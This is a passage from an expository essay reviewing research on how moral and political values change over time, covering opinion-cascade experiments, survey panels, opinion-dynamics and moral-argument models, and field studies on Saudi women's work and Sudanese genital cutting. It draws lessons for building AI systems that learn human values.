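Most people care less about an unfamiliar song than about a political principle. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the same design to political and cultural opinions in two experiments with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans. In the first, run as a survey, participants agreed or disagreed with 20 statements, some about values such as obedience, loyalty to one's group and the character of students. In eight worlds of about 230 people each, the colour of the text showed which party had so far been more likely to agree. In two further worlds, participants were not shown this information.

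Without this information, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any of the statements. With it, the average gap between the parties more than doubled, but on 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For example, most Democrats endorsed the statement about student character and most Republicans rejected it in one world, while the reverse happened in four others.

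The first ten people to respond in a world strongly influenced the rest, and their answers predicted the outcome much better than partisans' independent opinions did. The gap between the parties among these ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed, whereas the gap among people who answered without any information about others correlated at only 0.18 with the eventual result.

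For value learning, this is the most worrying of the experiments with parallel worlds. A system trained in one world would learn that Republicans value obedience more than Democrats do, and a system trained in another might learn the opposite, even though the difference in each world's data would be large and clear. But Macy and colleagues chose statements on which people had few settled opinions, and they asked each participant to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", which encourages loyalty to the party. The experiment shows how positions on a new controversy can arise by accident, but it doesn't show that positions on abortion or slavery arose that way. Seeing which party agreed with a statement would probably not have swayed people who had argued about those questions for decades.

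### Whether early accidents correct themselves

If people sometimes follow their own taste, a song's undeserved lead might fade as more of them choose. *Leading the Herd astray* reports a test of this on another music site, with 12,207 participants. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the biggest hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The market as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered.

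A variant of the Polya urn helps to explain why both things can happen. Suppose 60% of listeners would choose song A over song B on their own, but a false record gives A only 20 of the first 100 downloads. Each newcomer copies a random earlier download with probability s and otherwise follows their own taste. If x is A's share after n downloads, then on average

0.6 − x ∝ 1 / n^(1 − s)

With s = 0.5, the gap falls from 40 percentage points to 20 by 400 downloads, and to 10 by 1,600. With s = 0.9, the gap takes 102,400 downloads to fall to 20. False popularity always fades in this version, but it can easily outlast the experiment, or the period in which a developer collects data. If people favour the leader more than proportionally, as conformists do, false popularity may never fade.

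Recovery from early influence also depends on people having preferences of their own. Listeners had tastes in music before they saw any chart, and the best songs could recover because people liked them when they heard them. On most of Macy and colleagues' statements, the parties hardly differed without influence, and the effect of influence did not weaken as the experiment went on. The correlation with the first ten people was still 0.65 when the researchers counted only those who came after the first hundred.

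A developer can apply Salganik and colleagues' method by having some raters answer before they see anyone else's views and comparing their answers with those of people who have seen them. This works well for questions on which people already have leanings. On a new moral question, the independent answers may show mainly that people have not yet made up their minds, and the system would do better to report that than to adopt whichever side became more popular by chance.

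## Surveys that follow opinions over time

Testing the stability condition requires data collected over years, because people can keep a value for life and laboratory experiments last only minutes or hours. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, which regularly interviews a sample of Americans about their opinions, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) use this example in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* to ask how such changes happen.

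Adults may keep revising their attitudes in ways that persist (active updating), or they may form attitudes early and return to them after temporary changes (settled dispositions). In the second case, a population's values change mainly through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different values reach adulthood.

### Why three interviews are needed

Let yᵢ(t) be person i's answer to a question at interview t. Under active updating, each answer starts from the previous one:

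yᵢ(t) = yᵢ(t − 1) + νᵢ(t)

Under settled dispositions, each answer starts from a baseline Uᵢ that the person formed before the study began:

yᵢ(t) = Uᵢ + νᵢ(t)

In both equations, ν is whatever is new at a given interview, such as a recent news story or a misread question. Under active updating, it carries over into every later answer, but under settled dispositions it disappears by the next interview.

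Suppose a woman rates the importance of obedience in children at 4 out of 10 and, two years later, at 8. Both equations allow this, so two interviews can't tell them apart. But they imply different guesses about a third interview. Under active updating the best guess is 8, her latest answer, and the first answer adds nothing. Under settled dispositions, the two answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, so the best guess is 6. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one formula:

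E[y(3)] = α + β[φ y(2) + (1 − φ) y(1)]

φ is the weight on the more recent of two earlier answers when predicting a third. It is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions and rises towards 1 if they actively update their opinions. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and is zero if people answer at random.

The same choice of weights arises whenever a value learner has old data about a user. Replacing earlier answers with the latest one is right if φ is close to 1. If φ is 0.5, a system that does this discards half its evidence and may treat a passing mood as a change of values.

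### What the American panels found

Kiley and Vaisey applied the formula to 183 items from the General Social Survey, using panels from between 2006 and 2014 in which the same people were interviewed three times over four years. They found no sign of updating for 75 of the items, about 40%. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would give their second answer again at the third interview. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is slightly too low. If 37 people changed their answer lastingly and the other 220 split evenly,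 37 + 110 = 147 people would repeat their second answer. Those 37 people are only 1.6% of the sample over two years, but at that rate about 15% of people would change their minds over twenty years, if different people changed each time.

Some items showed much more updating, including all six questions about gay rights. Leading politicians were changing their positions on same-sex marriage during this period. Support for legal marijuana was also rising, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to cohort replacement. The surveys can't show whether the people who changed their answers on gay rights had come to support those rights or had stopped hiding their support, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification.

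Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, largely because a new president took office between interviews and people were judging a different government. Changes in public behaviour, such as joining a party or going to church, also tended to last longer than changes in private attitudes. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which is a reason to keep going. A lasting change in behaviour therefore does not always indicate an equally lasting change in values.

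Of the 108 items with some updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older people. Younger people updated more on 14 of these and less on the other eight, which included whether ageing parents should live with their children. Evidence that people updated on whether they called themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after the age of 30.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same items using all three answers instead of only predicting the last. If people's dispositions are settled, their answers should be as similar four years apart as two years apart, whereas if they are updating, the similarity should decline with time. Vaisey and Kiley treated each item in each panel as a separate dataset, giving 536 in total. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active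 updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three items, which were reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars, and none of these is a value.

### What the short panels can miss

Neither method can estimate how many people are changing. Kiley and Vaisey also warn that errors in measuring attitudes push φ towards 0.5, and a short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose everybody follows the active updating equation exactly. Set the variance of people's true attitudes at the first interview to 1, let lasting changes add a variance of v between interviews, and let each recorded answer contain an error with variance m. The formula then gives

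φ = (m + v + mv) / (2m + v + mv)

With perfect measurement (m = 0), φ is 1, as it should be. With m = 0.5 and v = 0.05, φ is only 0.53, which looks very much like settled dispositions. Yet after twenty years, or ten intervals, the accumulated changes would have a variance of 0.5, half the variance of the original differences between people.

The formula would also miss a shift that moved everyone by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs it. This is less worrying because Vaisey and Kiley tested for such a shift, and a model with no lasting individual change and no shift in the average fitted 83% of the datasets acceptably.

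Longer panels detect slow change better. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found strong evidence that people change persistently over their lives. The changes depended partly on earlier experiences and varied more among younger generations. But they were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuated considerably from year to year.

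Kiley later returned to the dispute in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which argues that researchers should have been asking how much people change, not whether they change. It measures how much of the systematic variation in people's answers comes from change within individuals. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, such change was common but generally small. It was less common among American college graduates than among other Americans, so a developer whose raters are mostly graduates might underestimate how much other users will change.

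The two sides now seem to disagree mainly about emphasis. For a system that will act on someone's values for a few years, treating an adult's attitudes as settled is a good first assumption. That assumption is much less safe over several decades, and the four-year panels are too short to measure how much less.

### Opinion models against a forecast of no change

Models of opinion dynamics could in principle fill this gap by predicting how opinions will change. Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested four of them in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*. Two were the bounded confidence models of Deffuant and of Hegselmann and Krause, one was derived from experimental data, and one combined several psychological effects. They tuned each model on earlier rounds of the European Social Survey, held every two years, then used each later round to predict the next.

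They scored the models against a baseline that simply repeats the previous round. If E is the total distance between the predicted and actual distributions of opinion, the score is

V = 1 − E(model) / E(no change)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model only as accurate as the baseline scores 0. If the baseline misses by 0.05 per round, a model that misses by 0.04 scores 0.2, and one that misses by 0.06 scores −0.2.

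On data generated by the models themselves, the procedure usually recovered their behaviour when opinions had changed enough. The exception was the model with several psychological effects, which varied too much from run to run. On the real data, the scores were around zero. Tuning had made most models "freeze", for example by setting the confidence threshold so low that nobody influenced anybody. This happened even though Moor-Smith and Carpentras had chosen six series in which opinions changed considerably, including trust in other people in Hungary and attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom.

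The Deffuant model can be expected to do poorly because it keeps the population's average opinion constant, so no choice of parameters can reproduce a rise or fall in a country's average trust. The test also penalises models with a lot of randomness, and other opinion models might do better. But a developer who wanted to project survey results forward would have no reason to prefer any of these four models to reusing the last round's figures.

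The European Social Survey is cross-sectional. It interviews different people each time, so it can't show how individuals' opinions change. If 60% of a country trusts other people in both 2016 and 2018, perhaps nobody changed, or perhaps 20% of the population lost trust while another 20% gained it. If the figure rises to 65%, persuasion or cohort replacement could explain the increase. Moor-Smith and Carpentras accept such data as an imperfect substitute for following individuals because their models are meant to reproduce the overall distribution. A model could reproduce that distribution and still be wrong about who influenced whom.

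### Which side has the better arguments

Another approach uses the arguments people make to predict which way opinions will move. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) explain in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* that almost everyone accepts arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty as relevant to moral questions, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. A position that people can defend with the first kind of argument has an advantage because it can win over both liberals and conservatives.

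Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the mathematics. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the position with the advantage, and q the share of liberals in the population. The position's overall support is then p = ql + (1 − q)c. In each round a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion with probability d, and an argument of a kind they accept changes their mind with probability s. The size of the advantage, a, runs from 0 to 1 and makes liberals less likely to switch away from the position. The changes in one round are

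Δl = ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

Δc = ds[(1 − c)p − c(1 − p)] = dsq(l − c)

Conservatives find both sides' arguments equally persuasive, so they move only because they keep meeting liberals, who have already moved. Suppose half the population is liberal, support starts at 50% in both groups, a = 0.5 and ds = 0.1. After ten rounds, 61% of liberals and 52% of conservatives hold the position. After twenty, the shares are 69% and 57%, and both eventually approach 100%.

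If everyone is liberal, the first equation becomes Δl = dsa·l(1 − l). This is the rule for payoff-biased copying with B = dsa, so a position with better arguments spreads along the same S-shaped curve as a better tool. Its rise is evidence that people find the arguments persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement.

To measure the advantage, Eriksson and colleagues asked people a moral question and had them tick the arguments that supported their own answer, then the ones an opponent would use. Someone who ticks two of the four widely accepted kinds of argument for "yes" and one for "no" gives "yes" a score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The researchers averaged these scores over all participants. Liberals' and conservatives' scores correlated at 0.92, so people seem to agree about which arguments belong to which side even when they disagree about the answer.

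### How well the arguments fit past trends

The first large test, published in 2019, covered 74 moral issues and 44 years of American polling. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that the advantage in arguments about harm and fairness explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion moved, and that arguments about loyalty, authority and purity explained little.

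In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says that opinion on same-sex marriage has changed rapidly because supporters appeal to fairness, while opponents appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia has changed more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between advantage and change on 27 issues in another long-running American survey, and *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 for 35 policies.

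These are strong results for such a simple model, but the researchers tested it only on trends that had already happened. As a position becomes popular, its supporters may also learn to defend it in terms of fairness, in which case the arguments would partly be a result of the trend. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether the advantages stay the same over time. A forecast avoids this problem because a future trend can't have influenced the measurements.

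### A forecast made in advance

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) forecast changes in opinion on 102 moral issues in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*. They published their predictions and the rule for judging them before the General Social Survey released its next results. The pandemic delayed the survey to 2021, so they extended the predicted changes from two years to three. The survey included 60 of the 102 issues.

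The table shows the average squared error, in percentage points squared, for three forecasting methods. The first column is a test in hindsight, in which the researchers used polling data only up to 2010 but argument ratings collected later.

| Forecast | 2018, in hindsight from 2010 | 2021, in advance | 2021, without 14 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.9 | 32.7 | 21.3 |
| Continue the past trend | 27.8 | 29.7 | 18.3 |
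| Arguments | 19.9 | 29.7 | 15.7 |

The forecast based on arguments beat the forecast of no change, which was the researchers' own test, but it reduced the typical error only from 5.7 percentage points to 5.4. On a score like that of Moor-Smith and Carpentras, but with squared errors, it would get about 0.09. It got the direction of change right for 68% of the issues, compared with 60% for a forecast that continued past trends, but it was no more accurate overall than that forecast.

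The last column leaves out issues connected with the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol, such as police violence and free speech for people who advocate a military takeover. Without them, the forecast based on arguments was clearly the best. But the researchers chose what to exclude after seeing the results, so the column is weaker evidence than the one before it. A developer also can't know in advance which events to exclude. The survey had changed too, from in-person interviews to an online questionnaire, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent changes in opinion may reflect who chose to answer.

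Strimling and colleagues expected their method to predict better over longer periods, because the effects of single events fade while the steady effect of arguments accumulates. They published predictions up to 2030, which will be a much better test than three unusual years.

### Whether arguments change individual minds

Jansson and Strimling tested the mechanism directly in an experiment with 375 Americans, using data from 2018. Participants rated their agreement with nine moral positions on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later they rated them again, after reading either a short argument for each position or no argument. One group read arguments based on harm and fairness, and another read arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity.

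| Arguments read | Average change, liberals | Average change, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Harm and fairness | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | −5.5 | +4.5 |

This is the pattern the model assumes. Arguments about harm and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while the other arguments moved only conservatives. For liberals, the difference between −5.5 and −3.3 could easily be due to chance. Reading a suitable argument, compared with reading nothing, raised agreement by eight or nine points on a 200-point scale, which is a fair amount for a few sentences.

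However, participants gave their second rating immediately after reading the argument. Even if people have settled dispositions, their ratings would shift at first and then return to baseline, so the experiment can't resolve the dispute with Kiley and Vaisey. Jansson and Strimling call for research on whether such changes persist. A third rating some months later would help test this.

They also object that public opinion has changed too fast for differences between generations to explain. For some issues, arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose adult life lasts 60 years and generations are of equal size, so that a sixth of adults are replaced every decade. In the 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues, the odds of someone accepting homosexuality rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade on average across countries. At that rate, support that starts at 50% reaches 66% in ten years. For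 cohort replacement alone to produce this rise, support would have to be about 94 percentage points higher among people entering adulthood than among those dying, which is hardly possible. But a rise from 50% to 55% in a decade, which is closer to the average rate for abortion or prostitution, requires a gap of only 30 points.

Rapid change on a prominent issue probably involves many adults changing their minds, as also happened with gay rights in the American panels, but slower change doesn't have to. The moral argument model could still be right about the direction of change if the arguments mostly persuade teenagers, who then keep their opinions for life.

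### Whether countries are becoming more alike

If the same arguments have the advantage everywhere, values should move in the same direction everywhere. Strimling and colleagues tested this with surveys of 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They randomly divided the societies into two groups 300 times, and the correlation between the two groups' patterns of change ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. The advantage in arguments correlated at 0.63 with the average change. The prediction failed most clearly for equal rights for legal immigrants, which arguments about fairness favour but which lost support. They suggest that growing immigration raised practical concerns that their measure leaves out.

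Yet Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' values have become less alike. They analysed 40 values in the World Values Survey, using responses from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each value, they calculated the standard deviation of the countries' averages in each wave. It rose for 27 of the 40 values, including by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Most of the growth came in the earlier waves, and the 33 countries with data from each decade showed no significant increase between the 2000s and the 2010s.

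The two findings are compatible if countries move in the same direction at different speeds. Suppose 20% of people in one country and 10% in another accept a practice, and the log odds of acceptance rise by 0.8 per decade in the first and 0.3 in the second. After forty years the shares are 86% and 27%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 59. After a century they are almost 100% and 69%, and the gap has shrunk to 31. Strimling and colleagues found that opinions change faster in societies that rely more on arguments about harm and fairness. Divergence might therefore be temporary and give way to agreement, though forty years of data is not enough to establish this.

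Some countries have also moved in opposite directions. Between the first survey in each country and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The gap between the two countries grew from 7 points to 31, but a system that tracked only their simple average would show almost no change, from 35.5% to 33.5%.

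Rising income also does not have the same effect everywhere. Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes per person in both 2000 and 2020, and incomes roughly doubled in each over that period. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Neighbouring countries have become more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values grew from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. If a developer lacks recent data for a country, data from its neighbours are therefore a better guide than they used to be, and a better guide than a world average.

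Everyday norms may be changing in a similar way. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a general trend toward permissiveness, with continuing differences between societies.

### How fast a snapshot ages

Suppose a developer surveys a country today and none of its adults ever changes their mind again. If adult life lasts 60 years, a sixth of the adults will be new in ten years and a third in twenty. If 80% of the people entering adulthood hold some value, compared with 30% of those dying, support rises by about 8 percentage points per decade. If half of adults hold the value today, 67% would hold it in twenty years.

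If a population's opinions changed only through cohort replacement, with young adults taking the place of older people, interviewing the original respondents again wouldn't reveal the change, because each of them would give the same answer as before. The developer would need new samples that include people who have recently become adults. But new samples alone can't show whether anyone has changed their mind, so the developer needs both kinds of survey to distinguish persuasion from cohort replacement.

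How a system should update depends on whom it serves. An assistant for one person over 30 can usually pool several years of answers and should be slow to treat a single unusual answer as a new value, except on issues under intense public debate. A system that applies one set of values to a whole country needs fresh data even if no individual's values change. If it will operate for twenty years, many of the people it will serve are still children, whom surveys of adults leave out. Kiley and Vaisey recommend more surveys of children and adolescents, because many attitudes seem to have settled by 18. Such surveys could give a developer several years' notice of changes in adult values.

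## Field studies and the historical record

Surveys show how stated opinions change, but not whether people act on those opinions or on what they think others expect. To compare a real custom with the norm models, researchers need data on private opinions, public behaviour and people's beliefs about one another from the same place. A few teams have collected such data, but for the largest moral changes, such as the end of slavery, researchers have only the historical record.

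### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

In a 2018 survey of about 1,500 young married men across Saudi Arabia, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked whether pluralistic ignorance could explain part of this gap. They found that 92% of the men underestimated how many others agreed.

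The main experiment took place in Riyadh in October 2017, with 500 married men aged 18 to 35. They came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each man knew half of his group on average. Each answered the question anonymously on his phone and then guessed how many in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. In all, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%. A random half of the men then saw the true figure for their group. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

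| Outcome | Men not shown the figure | Men shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The first three differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the last could easily be. Because the researchers assigned the information at random, we can be fairly confident that it caused the extra sign-ups. The later results are somewhat weaker because they rely on what husbands reported, and about a quarter of the men were missing from the follow-up.

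Misperception seems to explain only part of the gap between opinion and behaviour. About two thirds of the men who saw the true figure still took the gift card. A man can agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to take a job, and many of the wives already worked from home. A learner that replaced the 4% with the 82% would better estimate what men think women should be free to do, but not what each household wants.

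The information may also have created new pressure. Among the 65 men who opposed women working outside the home, sign-ups rose by an estimated 11 percentage points or so, though the group was too small to rule out chance. If the rise was real, some of these men may have changed their minds, and others may have acted against their own opinion once they knew they were outnumbered. The effect was just as large when Bursztyn and colleagues counted only men who already approved, so most of the change probably brought behaviour closer to private opinion.

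A second experiment tested women's own choices. A survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, which they could do by phone from home or, for 20% more pay, in person at a shopping mall. Of the women who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the mall. The share was 15 points higher among those who heard about the 82%, and the company's records show that more of them turned up for the work.

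*A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh and found that they too underestimated support for women working. But only 14% of the men and 23% of the women disagreed that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and students were broadly right about how few did. Telling students about the high support for women's work did not make them more positive about working mothers, and on one related question it made them less positive. Pluralistic ignorance can therefore affect one opinion but not a closely related one, so a developer would have to check each question separately.

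### How common such mistakes are

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers that asked people about others' opinions, behaviour or circumstances. It counted an answer as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this generous standard, most respondents were right on only 20% of the questions.

The errors also tended to go in one direction. On almost half of the questions, the people on one side of the truth outnumbered those on the other by more than 2.5 to 1. Collecting more guesses doesn't cancel these errors, so a developer who asks raters what most people would prefer may get a consistently wrong answer. If the developer hoped to get beyond the raters' own tastes, that may fail too, because people's guesses about others were strongly related to their own views.

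Correcting people's beliefs usually worked, but large changes in behaviour mostly appeared only when researchers measured them immediately afterwards, so the effect on Saudi job applications was unusually lasting. Bursztyn and Yang warn that researchers may be more likely to publish a study if it finds a misperception, so such mistakes may be less common than the review suggests. They also note that studies usually treat what people say about their own opinions as the "truth". Where a subject carries stigma, people's guesses about others may be more accurate than those statements.

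### Female genital cutting in Sudan

Female genital cutting has no documented health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and death. Many researchers and development agencies have explained its survival as a coordination problem in the marriage market. In the simplest version, families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. A marriage is worth b to each family, and cutting costs c, which includes the girl's pain and the danger to her health. If a share q of families cut, a family that cuts can expect qb − c and one that doesn't can expect (1 − q)b. Cutting is the better choice only if

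q > (b + c) / (2b)

With b = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 60%. Communities where more than 60% of families cut should move to 100%, and those below the threshold should move to zero. Where everyone cuts, a campaign would have to persuade just over 40% of families to stop together, and the rest would then have a reason to follow. Agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on programmes of this type. Their staff win over families gradually, then hold a public declaration where those families announce they have abandoned cutting.

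If this explanation is right, the share of girls who are cut should be near 0% or 100% in almost every community. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might hide cutting, so the researchers looked for henna. Families in Gezira almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her early childhood. Traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the usual local word for being cut, during a routine examination.

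The estimated rate was 100% in one community. The other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating a low group from a high group. A statistical model with a separate rate for each community fit the data far better than one with two types of community, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

A mixed community could still contain two separate marriage markets, one where everyone cuts and one where nobody does. Efferson and colleagues extended the model to allow separate markets within a community and found that a mixture was still unstable. They also tested the implicit attitudes of 2,260 adults by measuring how readily they associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. If two opposed norms existed side by side, the scores should have formed two clusters, but they formed only one.

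### What the Sudanese data mean for campaigns

These results are strong evidence against a pure coordination norm in Gezira, but not against social pressure. In the simple marriage model, all families have the same things to gain and lose. But families that differ in what they privately want can settle at a stable mixture even if they respond strongly to one another.

Brock and Durlauf's model of social pressure shows how. Suppose that without any pressure, between 40% and 60% of families would cut, depending on the community. With a pressure of J = 0.8, the actual rates would run from 21% to 79%, again with no gap in the middle. Pressure exaggerates the differences between communities, but each has only one equilibrium, so there is no tipping point. If a campaign temporarily lowered a community's rate from 79% to 50% without changing private preferences, the rate would climb back. But if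 it changed enough minds that 50% of families would cut without pressure, instead of 60%, the actual rate would fall from 79% to 50% and stay there, a drop almost three times as large as the same persuasion would produce without social pressure.

Vogt made a related point to the University of Zurich's news service, which reported that a public declaration may simply gather families already inclined to stop. Other families may have private reasons for cutting, such as religious belief. However, Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the team had not tested interventions and so could not say which works best. The data undermine one argument for public declarations, but only a trial could show whether declarations work.

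Later theory combines the two kinds of motive. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* models both social penalties and private preferences, and adds a third, less harmful option. In Somalia, families are moving from an extremely invasive form of cutting to a milder one. The model addresses whether the milder form helps a society abandon cutting or becomes the new norm. A learner that recorded only whether a girl had been cut would miss the shift to the milder form.

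Some customs look more like coordination norms. Ye and Zino describe footbinding in rural China, where families who left a daughter's feet unbound harmed her chances of marriage. The practice survived official attempts to abolish it from 1665 onwards, then disappeared from northern and central China within about 30 years, starting in the 1910s. This resembles tipping, although a rapid change in what families gained from the practice could also have ended it quickly. Footbinding and genital cutting both affected whom a girl could marry, but that doesn't mean the same model fits both.

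### Climate and attachment to tradition

People also give up some customs more readily than others. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) tests whether people hold on to tradition more if their ancestors lived in a stable environment, where the previous generation's habits usually still worked.

In their model, the right action earns β and the wrong one loses β. Non-traditionalists pay a cost κ to find out which is right. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation for free. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be right. If a share x of people are traditionalists, each of them can expect

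β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / [1 − x(1 − Δ)]

The more traditionalists there are, the worse each one does, because they increasingly copy one another instead of someone who has checked. The population settles where both types do equally well, at

x = (κ − Δβ) / [κ(1 − Δ)]

With β = 10 and κ = 4, traditionalists make up 83% of the population if Δ = 10%, 36% if Δ = 30%, and none if Δ is 40% or more.

In the model, wherever both types exist, traditionalists must earn the same as non-traditionalists, here 10 − 4 = 6, so they choose correctly 80% of the time, whether they make up 36% or 83% of the society. For the authority condition, this means that a society's strong attachment to tradition is evidence that its environment has been stable, but not that its traditions work better than those of other societies.

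Traditions can still contain knowledge that nobody can explain. Giuliano and Nunn describe the Latin American custom of boiling maize with limestone or ash, which prevents a disease caused by a lack of niacin. People followed the custom for centuries without knowing this. A system that gave weight only to customs people could justify would have discarded it.

To measure stability, Giuliano and Nunn used temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other natural records. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations and calculated how much the average temperature varied across them. They then matched the results to the places where ethnic groups traditionally lived, and used the languages spoken in each country today to estimate the average variability its people's ancestors experienced.

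In the World Values Survey, people rate how closely they resemble someone to whom tradition is important, and Giuliano and Nunn coded the answers from 1 to 6. Across 75 countries, an increase of one standard deviation in climatic instability was associated with an average answer about 0.2 points lower, a moderate difference given that the country averages have a standard deviation of 0.55. The difference changed little when they controlled for income, distance from the equator and two measures of the complexity of ancestral societies.

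Countries with variable climates could still differ from others in ways these controls miss. Neighbouring countries also share much of their climate and history, so 75 countries provide fewer than 75 independent tests. Giuliano and Nunn therefore also made closer comparisons, for example between children of immigrants in the same American city. Those whose ancestors had lived in more variable climates were less likely to marry within their group or speak its language at home.

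Results for individuals are now in dispute. In a replication, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) found major discrepancies between the article's description of its analysis and its code. After they corrected most of these, the effect of climate was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that their tables were correct, that the critics had chosen less suitable samples, and that their conclusions held in every alternative. A published correction dealt with some of the discrepancies, and in a later version of the replication, Bertoli and colleagues describe the corrected relationship as "more nuanced".

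The replication didn't examine the comparison between countries, but that comparison is the most exposed to confounding, and the comparisons that should have reduced confounding are in dispute. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore too weak for a developer to use ancestral climate to predict how quickly a population's values will change.

### Anti-Semitism in German towns

Some attitudes have apparently lasted for centuries after the event that provoked them. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns accused Jews of causing the plague and murdered them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found that towns where this happened had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi Party. In between, many of these towns expelled their Jews and had few or no Jewish residents for generations.

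For much of that time, the townspeople had no Jewish neighbours, so an observer could have learned little about their attitude to Jews from how they behaved. Stories, sermons and plays may have kept that attitude alive. A value can therefore be very stable yet hardly appear in behaviour until circumstances change.

Giuliano and Nunn point out that persistence was weaker in towns with more trade or faster economic growth, which they see as consistent with their own hypothesis. Merchants and newcomers could also have brought different attitudes with them, which would weaken persistence even if nobody changed their mind. And the towns that attacked Jews in 1349 may have differed from others in some lasting way that independently encouraged both waves of violence. Comparing towns within one country makes this less likely than comparing countries would, but it can't rule it out because the attacks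 weren't randomly assigned.

### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

In 1750, slavery was legal in most of the world. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and began freeing the slaves in most of its colonies in 1834, and Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery in 1888. Historians disagree about whether abolition was bound to happen. If it was, moral opinion may tend to move in certain directions regardless of historical accidents. If it wasn't, the belief that slavery is wrong could have failed to spread, even though it is widely shared today.

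Some explanations make abolition likely. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain's Caribbean colonies were in economic decline after American independence, and that industrialists had come to see the protected sugar trade as an obstacle. On this view, reformers succeeded when slavery no longer suited powerful interests. Thomas Haskell suggested instead, in *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), that people learned through long-distance trade to consider the remote effects of their actions, which made them feel responsible for suffering they had previously thought beyond their control.

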